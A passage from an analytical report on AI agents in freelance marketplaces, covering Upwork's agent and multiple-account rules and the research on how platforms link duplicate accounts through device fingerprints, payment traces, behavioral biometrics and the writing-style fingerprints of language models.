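Upwork, by contrast, lets freelancers use AI to do the work but has been strict about automated searching and bidding. *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, summarizes terms that took effect in September 2025. Freelancers may use generative AI but may not pass off its output as their own original work, particularly if the client's contract forbids AI.

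As of July 2026, Upwork's help page defines a bot as any script, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests, collects data, or acts faster or more often than a person could. Even a tool that reloads a page on a timer can trigger a warning. Depending on the severity of the case and any earlier warnings, Upwork can also restrict the user temporarily or block them permanently. Users can apply for an API key, a credential that lets approved software send requests directly, but spamming proposals is forbidden even with a key.

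Upwork's official alternative is a new MCP server, which lets users connect their own AI agents to the site. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT to outside services. Upwork built the server partly because people were already trying to use agents on the site. Peter Sanborn, then Upwork's chief business officer, said in the August announcement that the company had started to see AI agents "attempting to log into Upwork" for their users.

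A limited test came first. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the rules for that test, which took effect on June 30. As ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026) describes them, they divided what an agent can do into three classes:

- **Read actions**, such as searching for jobs or viewing profiles. The agent can do these without asking.
- **Draft-confirm actions**, such as proposals, messages and job posts. The agent prepares them, and the user confirms before they go out.
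- **Binding actions**, which create a contract or move money. The agent can't do these at all. The user has to log in to Upwork and do them there.

Anything an agent writes that other users will see must carry a label saying an AI agent created it, and users may not hide or remove the label. The account's owner is responsible for everything the agent does. A second version of the terms followed on July 7, but ConductAtlas found it only rearranged the text into numbered sections.

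Upwork made the connection available to every client and freelancer on August 10, and since then it has been less clear which of these terms still apply. ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta Outputs License to Upwork* notes that the test terms apply until a user accepts replacement terms. When ConductAtlas last captured Upwork's terms, on October 21, it had detected no changes after July. That suggests the June rules, including the labels, still bind at least the people who joined during the test. Upwork's August announcement doesn't mention labels, so it is uncertain whether people who joined later are bound by the same rules.

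The evidence on human confirmation is mixed as well. According to one ConductAtlas summary, users confirm each proposal and message before it is sent, while according to the other, agents draft them "without per-action confirmation" and spend Connects whether or not the user approves. The two could be compatible if "drafting" means only preparing the text, but that would not explain the spent Connects. ConductAtlas is also not the most reliable source. A model writes its overview of Upwork's terms, and ConductAtlas has withdrawn 11 clauses attributed to those terms because the quoted words appeared in none of its copies. The experience of the client who has to confirm every change fits the stricter reading. The separate login for contracts and payments is the best-supported part, since the summaries agree on it.

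On its November 2026 earnings call, Upwork reported that the value of work that started through the connection grew by more than 150 percent from September to October, but it gave no starting figure. The connection changes little for premise 3, because it lets an AI use an account that somebody already has without adding new ones.

### Hard cases

Two spouses who freelance from one laptop are within the rule on all three platforms because each has one account, but they can easily break it by accident. If one of them is ill and the other logs in to finish a job, Upwork would count that as letting someone else work through the account. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they would need separate bank accounts for their pay, since the *Participation Agreement* forbids workers to share one. Fiverr warns users not to share an email address, phone number or payment details that someone could use to open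 further accounts. A married couple might share all three, and to a platform they can look much like one person with two accounts.

Suppose a thousand translators all use the same AI model. Their work may sound alike, and copies of the model may be doing nearly all of it. But each translator chooses jobs, decides what to send and answers to the client if the work is bad, so there are a thousand operators. The model's maker sells them a tool and does not control their accounts. Upwork's rules permit this arrangement as long as the translators don't misrepresent the work and their contracts allow AI, but Amazon Mechanical Turk would forbid it even for one worker.

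This case shows that the one-account rule limits how many accounts one party controls, and therefore how much of the income from AI labor it can collect through separate seller identities. The rule doesn't limit the total amount of AI labor in a marketplace, where a thousand accounts' worth can already be present legitimately.

An agency whose workers are all copies of an AI is harder to classify. If a person owns the agency and uses fifty copies as tools, the copies need no accounts, and the one-account rule doesn't prohibit the arrangement. Upwork requires each person in a company to have an account, but a copy is not a person. Giving each copy a name, a face and a profile to make the agency look fully staffed can conflict with the platforms' identity rules. Upwork expects account owners to use the name they go by in everyday life, and Fiverr forbids AI-generated pictures or video used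 to create or verify an account under a false identity.

If no human owns the agency, nobody can properly hold the main account. Under the rule, a user must log in to sign contracts and move money, and that user is meant to be a person. An AI with the password could presumably log in too, so the platform still has to find out who actually logged in.

The last case is one AI that works through accounts rented from real people. If the AI logs in as the owners, they are letting someone else work and communicate for them, which Upwork forbids. Someone could argue that an AI is not "anyone" in the sense Upwork's rule intends, but Amazon Mechanical Turk's wording, "any other person or entity", makes that argument harder.

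The case is harder if the owners use the official connection. Suppose a thousand people sign up for a service that connects an AI freelancer to their own Upwork accounts. The AI finds and does the work, and they confirm each step and keep a share of the money. Each person has one account, has authorized the agent and is responsible for what it does. This looks like the thousand translators with a more capable tool if the owners read the proposals and check the work, but like a thousand rented accounts if they press "confirm" without looking and pass most of the income on. Upwork's published rules don't yet define the boundary between the two.

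The second version satisfies only some of the reasons for the rule. The owners can't replace their accounts, so Friedman and Resnick's deterrent still works on them. But the ten proposals a client compares may all come from one AI, which is the situation Douceur described.

Human confirmation would not do much to stop it. One person could not do 60 hours of confirmations a day, but if a thousand owners shared the work, each would spend less than four minutes a day.

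However, the operator has to pay the owners. Suppose each account brings in $500 a month after expenses, and its owner wants $200 for the use of a name and the risk of a permanent ban. A thousand accounts would then leave the operator $300,000 a month instead of $500,000. Unlike the price of computing, the owners' share would not obviously fall as the operator grows, and it could rise once the people most willing to lend their names have done so. The earnings also arrive in the owners' names, so an operator that cannot show who it is would have little recourse if some owners kept the money, the account and the reviews.

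## Device, network and payment traces that link accounts

If an operator registers 50 accounts under 50 names, each may look ordinary on its own, but a platform that compares them may find that they share a laptop, a home network or a bank account. *Linking* means inferring from such shared traces that two or more accounts have the same operator.

### What a platform can compare

Freelance platforms reveal little about how they link accounts. Fiverr's *How we enforce policies* mentions automated and human review. It says that sellers can lose the right to sell if they operate multiple accounts or hide their online identity or location, but that logging in from different places does not trigger a flag by itself.

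Amazon's marketplace for goods also restricts multiple accounts, and its staff give sellers more detail. In *Multiple Accounts Appeals and Disputes*, Emet_Amazon, a staff member on the company's seller forum, advises sellers whom Amazon has linked to a store they don't recognize. The problem arises when a seller shares information with an account that currently can't sell. The post suggests four places to look:

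- the details used to register or maintain the account, such as an address that a spouse or roommate also sells from
- phones and computers that someone else has used to sell
- user permissions, which let another person work inside the account
- shared logins and passwords.

Permissions can connect people who have never met. If two sellers hire the same virtual assistant, that assistant's computer will have opened both accounts.

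*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025), a study of a large payment platform, divides the traces that link accounts into hard and soft links. A hard link is a shared phone number, email address, payment card, bank account or national ID. It strongly suggests one owner, though it can have an innocent explanation. A soft link is a shared device, cookie or network address, which may be a coincidence.

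| Trace | What two accounts have in common | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The same person's passport or ID number | Someone forgot an old account |
| Payout account | Earnings go to the same bank account | A student uses a parent's account |
| Phone number | The same number confirms both accounts | A couple shares a phone |
| Cookie | The same label, stored by the site in one browser | Two siblings use one laptop |
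| Device fingerprint | The same combination of browser and hardware features | Two people own the same phone model |
| Network address | Both connect through the same internet connection | Housemates share Wi-Fi |
| Login history | The same device opened both accounts over time | Both sellers hired the same assistant |

### Measuring a device fingerprint

A site can recognize a machine by its device fingerprint, which is the combination of its browser, hardware and software features. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) explains that fingerprinting leaves nothing on the user's device, so the user can't delete a fingerprint the way they can delete a cookie.

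The browser sends the site some features, such as its version and language, with every request. The site finds others by running scripts in the browser. To test for a font, a script displays some text in that font and measures its size. A browser without the font substitutes another, which usually takes up a different amount of space. A script can also draw an image with text, curves and colors. Different machines produce slightly different pixels for the same image.

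Researchers measure how much a fingerprint reveals in bits. If a fraction *P* of all browsers has a certain fingerprint, seeing it gives

information = −log₂ *P* bits.

Each bit of identifying information halves the number of browsers a fingerprint could belong to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of 10 bits, which can pick one browser out of 1,024. The fingerprint's *entropy* is the average number of bits over all browsers.

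The bits from two features can be added together only if the features are independent. A browser set to French time is probably also set to French, so knowing the language adds little. The correct total is the bits from the first feature plus whatever the second adds once the first is known.

*How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010), the first large measurement of browser fingerprints, collected 470,161 of them through a public test site. The fingerprints had an entropy of at least 18.1 bits, so at best only one in 286,777 other browsers would share a randomly chosen browser's fingerprint. In the sample, 83.6 percent of browsers had a unique fingerprint. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) analyzed 2,067,942 fingerprints from a popular French website and found that only 33.6 percent were unique.

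The two studies differ in at least four ways that help explain the gap:

- **Audience.** Eckersley's visitors came to a site about online tracking, and many had probably customized their browsers. The French visitors came for the weather forecast or political news.
- **Sample size.** A fingerprint is less likely to stay unique in a larger crowd. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew samples of about 119,000 from their own data, the unique share rose to 56 percent of personal computers and 29 percent of mobile devices.
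- **Plugins.** In 2010, browsers reported a long list of add-on programs such as Flash, and this list alone had 15.4 bits of entropy. In the French data it had 9.5. Browsers were already dropping these plugins, and in a simulation without them the unique share of personal computers fell from 35.7 to 16.5 percent.
- **Location.** About 98 percent of the French visitors had the same time zone setting, so the entropy of that feature fell from 3.04 bits to 0.16.

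Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) note in *Rethinking Fingerprinting* that some recent fingerprints use more than ten times as many features as the earlier ones and are again about as distinctive as Eckersley's, though they also change more often. In *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested WebGPU, which lets web pages run programs on the graphics processor. All 1,095 participants had different results, which added about 7.1 bits of information to what their browser and operating system already revealed.

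But a sample of 1,095 cannot show more than log₂ 1,095, or about 10.1 bits, however distinctive the devices are. A platform with a million accounts needs about 20 bits to give each its own fingerprint. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, reports that findings about uniqueness vary with the size of the dataset and that it is unclear whether they carry over to other devices and populations.

A platform can get a lot of information without special tests. According to *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026), the network address and the browser's description of itself together have roughly 18 bits of entropy for desktop browsers. Browsers have since reduced the detail in that description, which lowers the figure somewhat.

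### Half a trillion pairs

Eighteen bits would be plenty to find one known browser among a few thousand. Finding duplicate accounts is harder because the platform doesn't know in advance which accounts to compare. Among *n* accounts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a million accounts make about half a trillion pairs.

Suppose fingerprints were spread evenly over 18 bits, or 262,144 equally common values. Two unrelated accounts would match with a probability of 1 in 262,144, so among one million accounts, about 1.9 million pairs would match by chance. If 10,000 people each had one duplicate account and used the same device for both, only about one match in 190 would link accounts belonging to the same person.

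With 33 independent bits, there would be about 8.6 billion possible values and only 58 chance matches, compared with the same 10,000 real ones. This is why platforms combine signals. A shared device proves little by itself, but coincidence is a much less likely explanation when the accounts also share a network and phone number.

With 18 bits, about four accounts would share each fingerprint on average. A single duplicate would be indistinguishable from these accidental matches, but a careless account farm with a thousand accounts on one fingerprint would be obvious.

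Real fingerprints are unevenly distributed, which makes the problem worse. The largest group of identical devices in the French data contained 13,241 phones. If each phone belonged to a different seller, this one group would produce about 88 million false pairs. Even a thousand accounts on this kind of phone would not look strange.

Crichton and colleagues describe how a matching method with a low error rate can still produce too many false matches when it compares many accounts. An earlier study compared browser fingerprints made of 262 features and wrongly matched different browsers only 0.61 percent of the time. But half the pairs in its test came from the same browser, while in practice nearly all pairs come from different browsers. Comparing every pair among a million accounts at that error rate would produce about three billion false matches.

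The method becomes more useful if something else narrows the search first. If the platform divided the million accounts by network into 10,000 groups of 100 and compared fingerprints only within each group, false matches would fall to about 300,000. That is still too many to justify banning anyone on a match alone, and the platform would also miss duplicates that connect through different networks.

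Crichton and colleagues combined browser fingerprints with patterns in which websites people visit, and calculated a theoretical F1 score of 0.869 for 100,000 users. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most true matches and few false ones. A freelance platform probably couldn't reproduce this result, because it mostly sees what people do on its own site. It can look at timing and writing style instead, and it has payment details that an ordinary web tracker lacks.

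### How pairs become clusters

The platform can link any two accounts that share a strong trace. Accounts linked directly or through other accounts form a *cluster*. If accounts A and B have the same phone number, and B and C have the same payout account, all three belong to one cluster even though A and C share no trace.

The program starts with each account in its own group. It then goes through the links one at a time and merges the two groups each link connects, so it never has to examine all half a trillion pairs of accounts.

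If 200 accounts send their earnings to one bank account, the platform can link them as a single cluster, even if their names, devices and networks all differ. If it then catches one of them cheating, it has reason to examine the other 199, and banning the whole cluster would end 200 incomes. An operator has a strong reason to pool the earnings, because it wants to spend them.

Liu's system first merges each group of accounts joined by hard links into a single point, called a super-node. On the payment platform, this turned 25 million accounts into 7.7 million points. The system then adds up the soft links between points. Suppose accounts A, B and C have merged into one point, and D and E into another. If A and D share a device and C and E share a network address, the connection between the two points counts both links. Finally, the system looks for dense groups of connected points, which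 may be fraud rings.

Using soft links as well as hard links covered twice as many accounts as hard links alone, and Liu reports that precision remained high. Soft links matter because many fraud rings avoid reusing phone numbers, cards and other verified details. Rented accounts pose a similar problem for a freelance platform. Each has a different, real owner, so soft links may be all that connects them.

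Operators generally try to keep the traces of their accounts separate, but this gets harder as the farm grows, because each new account could share a trace with any existing one. Suppose an operator is careful enough that any two accounts have a 1 in 500 chance of sharing a trace strong enough to link them, whatever the size of the farm. In a farm of 100, about 82 percent of the accounts would have no link to any other. In a farm of 1,000, each account would have two links on average, and the mathematics of random networks predicts that about 80 percent of the accounts would end up in one cluster.

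The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and real mistakes don't happen at random, since one day's mistakes might link 30 accounts and none of the others. Still, the calculation is relevant to premise 4, that accounts last long enough to pay. A small farm's survival record may not be a good guide to how long a farm of 1,000 would last.

Errors also accumulate along chains of links. If each link has a 95 percent chance of being right, there is only about a 77 percent chance that all five links in a chain are right. Shared service providers may cause some of these errors. In *My account is linked to unknown account*, Seller_h1ZiyqrxHRQh3 reports adding a new logistics address on June 11, 2024. The next day, Amazon linked the seller to an unknown store, and after appeals it named a second and then a third. The address may have been the cause, but the seller could not find out.

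Companies can also work together to find clusters of linked accounts. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) proposes that banks turn each device fingerprint into a scrambled code and share only the codes and a count of each device's fraudulent transactions. One bank could then recognize a device that another had caught, without either seeing the other's customer data. In a simulation, the banks detected fraud as well as a single bank with all of their histories. The test used payment data, but a similar system could in principle help freelance platforms recognize an operator who spreads accounts across several sites.

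### Fingerprints of AI browsing agents

An AI that works through a website also leaves traces, which researchers have recently begun to measure. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. They trained a program to tell the agents from the students and from one another. The program reached an F1 score of about 0.8 with browser fingerprints alone, and a nearly perfect score with behavior such as typing and scrolling.

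Browser fingerprints did worse because they mostly describe the computer. Three agents on the same Mac (OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use) produced the same fingerprint. A freelancer who runs an agent on a personal laptop would therefore probably keep much the same fingerprint. Several copies on one machine would tend to look like one device, which helps a platform link their accounts.

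Agents that run on their maker's servers cause the opposite problem. Meta's Manus had the same fingerprint in 96.6 percent of its sessions. If a platform already knows that two accounts use Manus, this shared fingerprint adds only about 0.05 bits of identifying information. A thousand honest translators who all used Manus could look as if they shared one computer, so the platform would need other evidence to tell them from a farm.

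In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified AI agents by combining request timing, network connection details, the information browsers send with each request, and behavior on the page. Their program told six agents, people and ordinary web crawlers apart with 100 percent accuracy. After three requests, its F1 score was already above 0.6. Gemini and Claude looked almost identical at the network level, but they used the page differently.

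In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) used 1,383 visits by agents, people and other bots to distinguish six agents from people and from each other. They found that attempts at disguise often made agents easier to recognize. Eckersley noticed something similar in 2010, when 378 browsers claimed to be iPhones but reported having Flash, which iPhones did not support.

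These results are of limited use for linking accounts because the programs identify which product is visiting, such as Claude or Manus, and not who controls it. Two accounts that both use Claude may belong to one operator or to two of Claude's many customers. All three studies were also controlled tests of a few products under known conditions. Detection in practice may lag behind these results. Cloudflare, whose services many websites use to block bots, detected only one of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' test.

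Recognizing an agent product can still help a platform that requires users to declare their agents, because the platform can question a supposedly human seller whose account behaves like a known agent. But Upwork's official connection for AI agents may leave fewer such traces, because an agent that sends requests directly doesn't need to move a mouse or scroll. If a thousand people let one service work through their accounts, Upwork could presumably see which service was connecting, but that alone wouldn't show whether the owners were supervising the work.

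### Shared homes, changing devices and privacy

People who live or work together are the most obvious source of false links. In *Urgent Help Needed*, Seller_rKGFT1cwev1s3 describes renting a room in a shared house where another tenant also sold on Amazon. Amazon suspended the seller's account because of a link to the tenant's. Emet_Amazon replied that sharing a network "can establish a connection", and asked whether the two had also shared devices or other information. To get the account back, the seller had to wait until Amazon reinstated the tenant's account or document a separation from the tenant's business, for example with a termination agreement, which housemates who never did business together may not have.

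Fingerprints could help here, because they can usually distinguish machines that share a network address. If two housemates have always used different laptops, the platform has less reason to treat them as one seller, although one person could use both laptops. Office computers are harder to tell apart when they all have the same software. Eckersley found signs of such identical machines at 2,585 network addresses, where the same fingerprint appeared with two alternating cookies.

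Traces also change over time. Crichton and colleagues cite measurements in which users reset about 10 percent of cookies within a day and just over 30 percent within a month. Internet providers regularly reassign most home network addresses, and 90 percent of addresses worldwide stay with one user for less than ten days. According to *SoK*, 80 percent of browser fingerprints change within ten days. An update, a new font or an external monitor can change a fingerprint.

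A browser fingerprint is often still recognizable after it changes, because most of its features stay the same. In Eckersley's data, 37.4 percent of returning visitors had a fingerprint that changed at least once. A simple program tried to match new fingerprints to old ones, and 99.1 percent of its guesses were correct. But Crichton and colleagues note that such methods perform poorly with large populations.

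A freelance platform can track its users more easily than an advertiser can track strangers, because its users log in. When a seller signs in on a new laptop, the platform can add the laptop's fingerprint to the account's history. It can search that history later, so two accounts that shared a browser once in March may still be linked in December, even if both have since changed devices. These records can also count against a seller who once borrowed a friend's computer.

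Many honest people use privacy tools that weaken these traces, for example by clearing cookies, hiding the network address or making many browsers look alike. A missing or unusual trace is therefore poor evidence of a farm. However, Fiverr prohibits hiding one's identity or location, so a seller who uses such tools may still attract attention.

Privacy law limits what a site may collect. To comply with European rules, Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected fingerprints only from visitors who had consented to cookies, because that consent also covered fingerprinting. If a platform needs the same consent and a seller refuses, the platform has less data to compare across accounts, though it would still have the seller's tax and payout details.

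## Behavior and writing style that link accounts

Two accounts that share no device, network or payment details may still behave alike. A person who runs both will tend to type with the same rhythm, work the same hours and explain things the same way. A *behavioral fingerprint* is a set of such habits that a platform can use to recognize an operator. It could be especially useful against rented accounts, because their documents belong to different, real people.

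Freelance platforms publish little about how they use behavior to link accounts. The direct evidence is mainly Upwork's rules, a US government list of warning signs, and data from Freelancer.com, another large marketplace. Nearly all the measured detection results come from social networks and laboratories, and may not apply to freelance platforms.

### How one session looks

*Behavioral biometrics* means recognizing users by how they type, scroll and move the pointer. A script on the page times how long the user holds each key and how long they wait before pressing the next. It can also record the pointer's speed, pauses and path. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent* (2026), earlier systems used such measurements to sort visitors into humans and bots, and AI agents now need their own category.

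In a laboratory test by Wang and colleagues, AI agents behaved differently from students. The team's program used 50 features of typing, scrolling and pointer movement, recorded in 1,000 runs by each agent and 546 by the students, and reached an F1 score of 0.999. Three agents pasted whole blocks of text. Claude usually filled in a text field without pressing any keys. Browser Use typed with only about five milliseconds between keys. Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent. The students typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

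Like browser fingerprints, these habits identify the agent rather than its user. Browser Use's typing speed is set in its code, so it types in much the same way for two strangers who run the same version. Typing rhythm might help a platform tell apart two housemates who share a laptop, but it would be far less useful if both let Browser Use do the typing.

Honest people can also behave in ways that look like AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends that researchers who run online studies log keystrokes, pointer movements and switches between windows. A participant who leaves the page and returns with a finished answer may have asked a chatbot. On a freelance platform, someone who drafts proposals in a word processor could produce the same pattern.

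An account's pace and hours can also stand out. The U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022) describes North Korean programmers who sell work under false or borrowed identities, sometimes sharing accounts within a team. Its warning signs for freelance platforms include accounts that stay logged in for a day or more and accounts that bid on many projects but win few.

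But honest sellers also typically bid often and win rarely. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzed 5.8 million proposals for web programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com. Over eight months, the average bidder sent about 20 proposals and won 0.11 jobs, or one job for roughly every 190 proposals.

Platforms can also see how long a seller takes to apply for a job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used Freelancer.com's click records to measure the time workers spent on each application. A long, detailed proposal that arrives ten seconds after the seller opens the job post probably came from software. But in April 2023, Freelancer.com gave many of its users a one-click AI tool for writing proposals, and Cui and colleagues found that workers sent most of its drafts with little or no editing. So speed alone is weak evidence of a farm. Upwork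 is stricter about automation, but it acknowledges that some browser extensions produce activity that looks much like data scraping, even when users consider them ordinary productivity tools.

### Accounts that act together

A platform can learn more by comparing accounts with each other. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that did this at Facebook. In one example, 450 accounts uploaded photos to promote diet pills. Over a week, they posted at around the same times from a few network addresses, while a sample of 450 ordinary accounts posted at scattered times from many addresses.

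SynchroTrap finds such groups in five steps.

1. **Record the actions.** Each record contains the account, the time and an object, such as the page the account liked or the network address it used.
2. **Match them.** Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object within a set period, such as an hour.
3. **Score each pair.** The similarity of accounts A and B is the number of matched actions ÷ (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions). If A has 40 actions, B has 50 and 30 of them match, the similarity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.
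4. **Form clusters.** The system links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold, and the links join accounts into clusters, as shared devices or bank accounts can.
5. **Drop small clusters.** Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost every account in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's specialists inspected random samples of the accounts and judged more than 99 percent malicious. Facebook's other detection methods had missed most of the accounts. Nobody knew how many malicious accounts existed, so these figures don't give a detection rate.

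Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among the reviewed accounts that had promoted rogue apps, attackers had taken over about 43 percent with malware and another 21 percent by tricking the owners. SynchroTrap could still group them because it relies on what accounts do, not on who registered them. The same approach might therefore help detect rented freelance accounts.

A freelance farm would probably be harder to find this way. Cao and colleagues suggest that malicious accounts act together partly because a customer has ordered, say, a certain number of likes by a deadline. Freelance accounts can work for different clients and share no target. Honest freelancers also often bid on the same job at about the same time. The average job in the Freelancer.com data drew 51 proposals, and job alerts can send many sellers to a new post at once.

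Two accounts bidding on the same job is weak evidence that one person runs both, but repeated overlap would be suspicious. In a category with 5,000 jobs a month, two sellers who each bid on 100 at random would both bid on about two of them, a similarity of 0.01 (shared jobs divided by all jobs either seller bid on). If they shared 60 jobs, the similarity would be 0.43. Real sellers specialize, which makes their bids overlap more than random ones, so the platform would have to compare them with others in the same field.

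Too little overlap can also look strange. Among 500 unconnected sellers who bid at this rate, there would be about 250,000 cases of two sellers choosing the same job. If 500 accounts bid this often and never choose the same job, someone is probably coordinating them.

*Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes a later method, in which a program learns from examples to classify entire groups of accounts that may have come from the same actor. It classifies groups because a single fake account may have a realistic name and a believable profile.

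For freelance sites, the guidance from the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI includes two signs that appear only when a platform compares accounts. Several developer accounts may use the same bid templates, or may all receive high ratings from one client account within a short time.

A shared way of working doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. Security Alliance's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes an eight-step routine for gaining control of freelance accounts through recruited collaborators. The routine recurs across platforms and identities, which the report takes as a strong sign of "coordination and knowledge sharing". But people can learn a routine from each other and then work for themselves. Honest freelancers who take the same online course on winning clients may also send very similar bids.

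### From recognizing authors to recognizing models

*Authorship attribution* uses features such as word choice, punctuation and recurring mistakes to work out who wrote a text. To link two accounts, a platform only has to decide whether the same author wrote for both, even if it doesn't know who that is.

Language models have made linking accounts much easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart. They tried to match each earlier profile to its partner among 10,000 later ones, half of which belonged to other people. A language model summarized the interests, personal details and writing habits in each profile. A search found the 15 most similar candidates, and a model chose the best one. Another model then ranked the proposed matches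 by comparing them with each other, so that the system could discard the doubtful ones.

The system found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. An older method, which compared only the forums people had posted in, found almost no true matches at that level of accuracy.

This result probably overstates what a freelance platform could do with proposals. The system relies heavily on what people reveal about themselves, and most proposals reveal less than years of Reddit comments. In a separate test that used only film reviews, it matched the profiles of 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

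In the main test, every earlier profile also had a match, while most freelance accounts have no duplicate. About 8 percent of the searches returned a wrong match. If 10,000 of a platform's million accounts had a duplicate, the same rates would produce about 6,800 correct matches and 76,000 wrong ones.

The Reddit users were also human. An AI that runs 50 accounts has no hometown or favorite films to reveal by accident. It can give each account a different life story, but the accounts would still share the model's writing style.

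That style is easy to recognize in laboratory conditions. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 answers each from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Shuffling the words hardly lowered the accuracy, so much of the difference was in word choice. The content also differed. For example, ChatGPT tended to give long, detailed explanations, while Claude was more concise.

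The models in this test are now about two years old, and the classifier only had to choose among five. It was less accurate with closely related models. Given answers from four sizes of the same Qwen model, it picked the right size 59.8 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance.

The most relevant result for linking accounts is that a classifier could barely tell from the text how someone had run the model. Sun and colleagues generated answers from a single model with different methods of choosing the next word. The classifier correctly identified which of two methods had produced an answer at most 60 percent of the time, little better than chance. Sun and colleagues did not test whether text from two customers with different instructions can be told apart, and instructions probably matter more than these settings.

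A newer test shows that models also have recognizable planning habits. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. All of them controlled the browser through the same *harness*, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. A classifier identified the model from the order and timing of its actions with an average F1 score of about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 by chance. The score rose from 0.27 after ten actions to 0.72 after 100, so longer sessions make a model much easier to identify.

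When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched to a different harness, the classifier did little better than chance. It had learned to recognize a model and a harness together. It may therefore mistake one operator who uses two harnesses for two operators, or link the accounts of strangers who use the same popular combination. After training on both harnesses, the classifier did well again.

### Five hundred similar proposals

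A farm of AI-run accounts could easily be more uniform than one run by people. If someone hires 50 people to run 500 accounts, each worker has their own typing rhythm, favorite phrases and mistakes, and some will ignore instructions. Copies of one model are more consistent. In Sun and colleagues' data, word overlap between two answers to the same request scored 0.66 when the same model wrote both and 0.50 when different models did, where 1 would mean the same words. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a platform might find the same fault in many accounts' work.

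One objection to linking accounts by writing style is that thousands of honest freelancers use the same models, so a shared style would identify the model rather than the operator.

An example can test both claims. A platform notices 500 proposals, each from a different account, with similar openings, the same structure and the recognizable style of one popular model. They could come from one operator with 500 accounts or from 500 freelancers who use the same tool.

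On Freelancer.com, 500 similar proposals are no longer remarkable, as they would have been before language models. Cui and colleagues found that workers used the site's own AI tool for 16.8 percent of all proposals after its launch. About a quarter of the workers with access used it for more than 90 percent of their bids. At that overall rate of 16.8 percent, an average job with 51 proposals would have had eight or nine from the tool. Across the two job categories, the tool would have produced about 4,000 proposals a day, or 500 every three hours.

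Recognizing that a proposal was written with a tool used for 16.8 percent of proposals gives only about 2.6 bits of identifying information, the measure used for device fingerprints. Singling out one account in a million takes about 20 bits.

Proposals also seem to reveal less about the person than they used to. Galdin and Silbert found that before language models, clients valued a noticeably more tailored proposal about as much as a bid $26 lower. Tailoring showed that the worker had made an effort and predicted that they would complete the job. After the models spread, it no longer predicted completion, and clients gave it much less weight.

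The objection is right about style alone. Suppose the platform estimates a one in ten chance that a single operator sent all 500 proposals. If 500 separate users of the model would be just as likely to produce this style as a single operator, finding it leaves the chance at one in ten.

The uniformity claim is still partly right, but the platform has to compare the 500 proposals with other text from the same model, not with human writing. Separate freelancers give the model different instructions and edit its drafts differently, so a farm that uses one set of instructions might produce more uniform proposals than they do. But a one-click tool may send the model much the same instructions for every user, and popular templates can spread among strangers. Neither study of Freelancer.com measured how similar separate users' proposals are, so there is no published baseline.

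Other evidence would separate the two explanations better.

| Evidence | 500 separate freelancers | One operator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from before the account used AI | Different styles | None, or the same style throughout |
| Editing of AI drafts | Some rewrite heavily, others change nothing | Much the same everywhere |
| Claimed experience | Different clients and projects | The same projects under different names |
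| Choice of jobs | Overlaps that fit their skills | Far too many overlaps, or almost none |
| Changes in style | When the model or tool changes for everyone | All together, while other users of the model stay the same |
| Payment and device traces | Few in common | Shared bank accounts or machines |

Old messages would not help much to link rented accounts, because the real owners may have written them. The writing style on a rented account might change abruptly, but so might the style of an honest freelancer who has just started using AI.

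Claimed experience can be much more revealing. For example, most of the 500 sellers might say they built a booking site for the same small hotel in Lisbon. If a farm would always show such a pattern and separate freelancers would show it only one time in 100, the chance that one operator runs the accounts rises from 10 percent to about 92 percent. The platform would still have to check whether the model invents this hotel for anyone who asks it to make up a portfolio, in which case the sellers could be dishonest without being a farm.

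Changes in proposals over time can help show whether accounts share an operator or only use the same model. A model update may change all its users' proposals on the same day. But if only these 500 accounts suddenly adopt a new structure, someone has probably changed their shared instructions.

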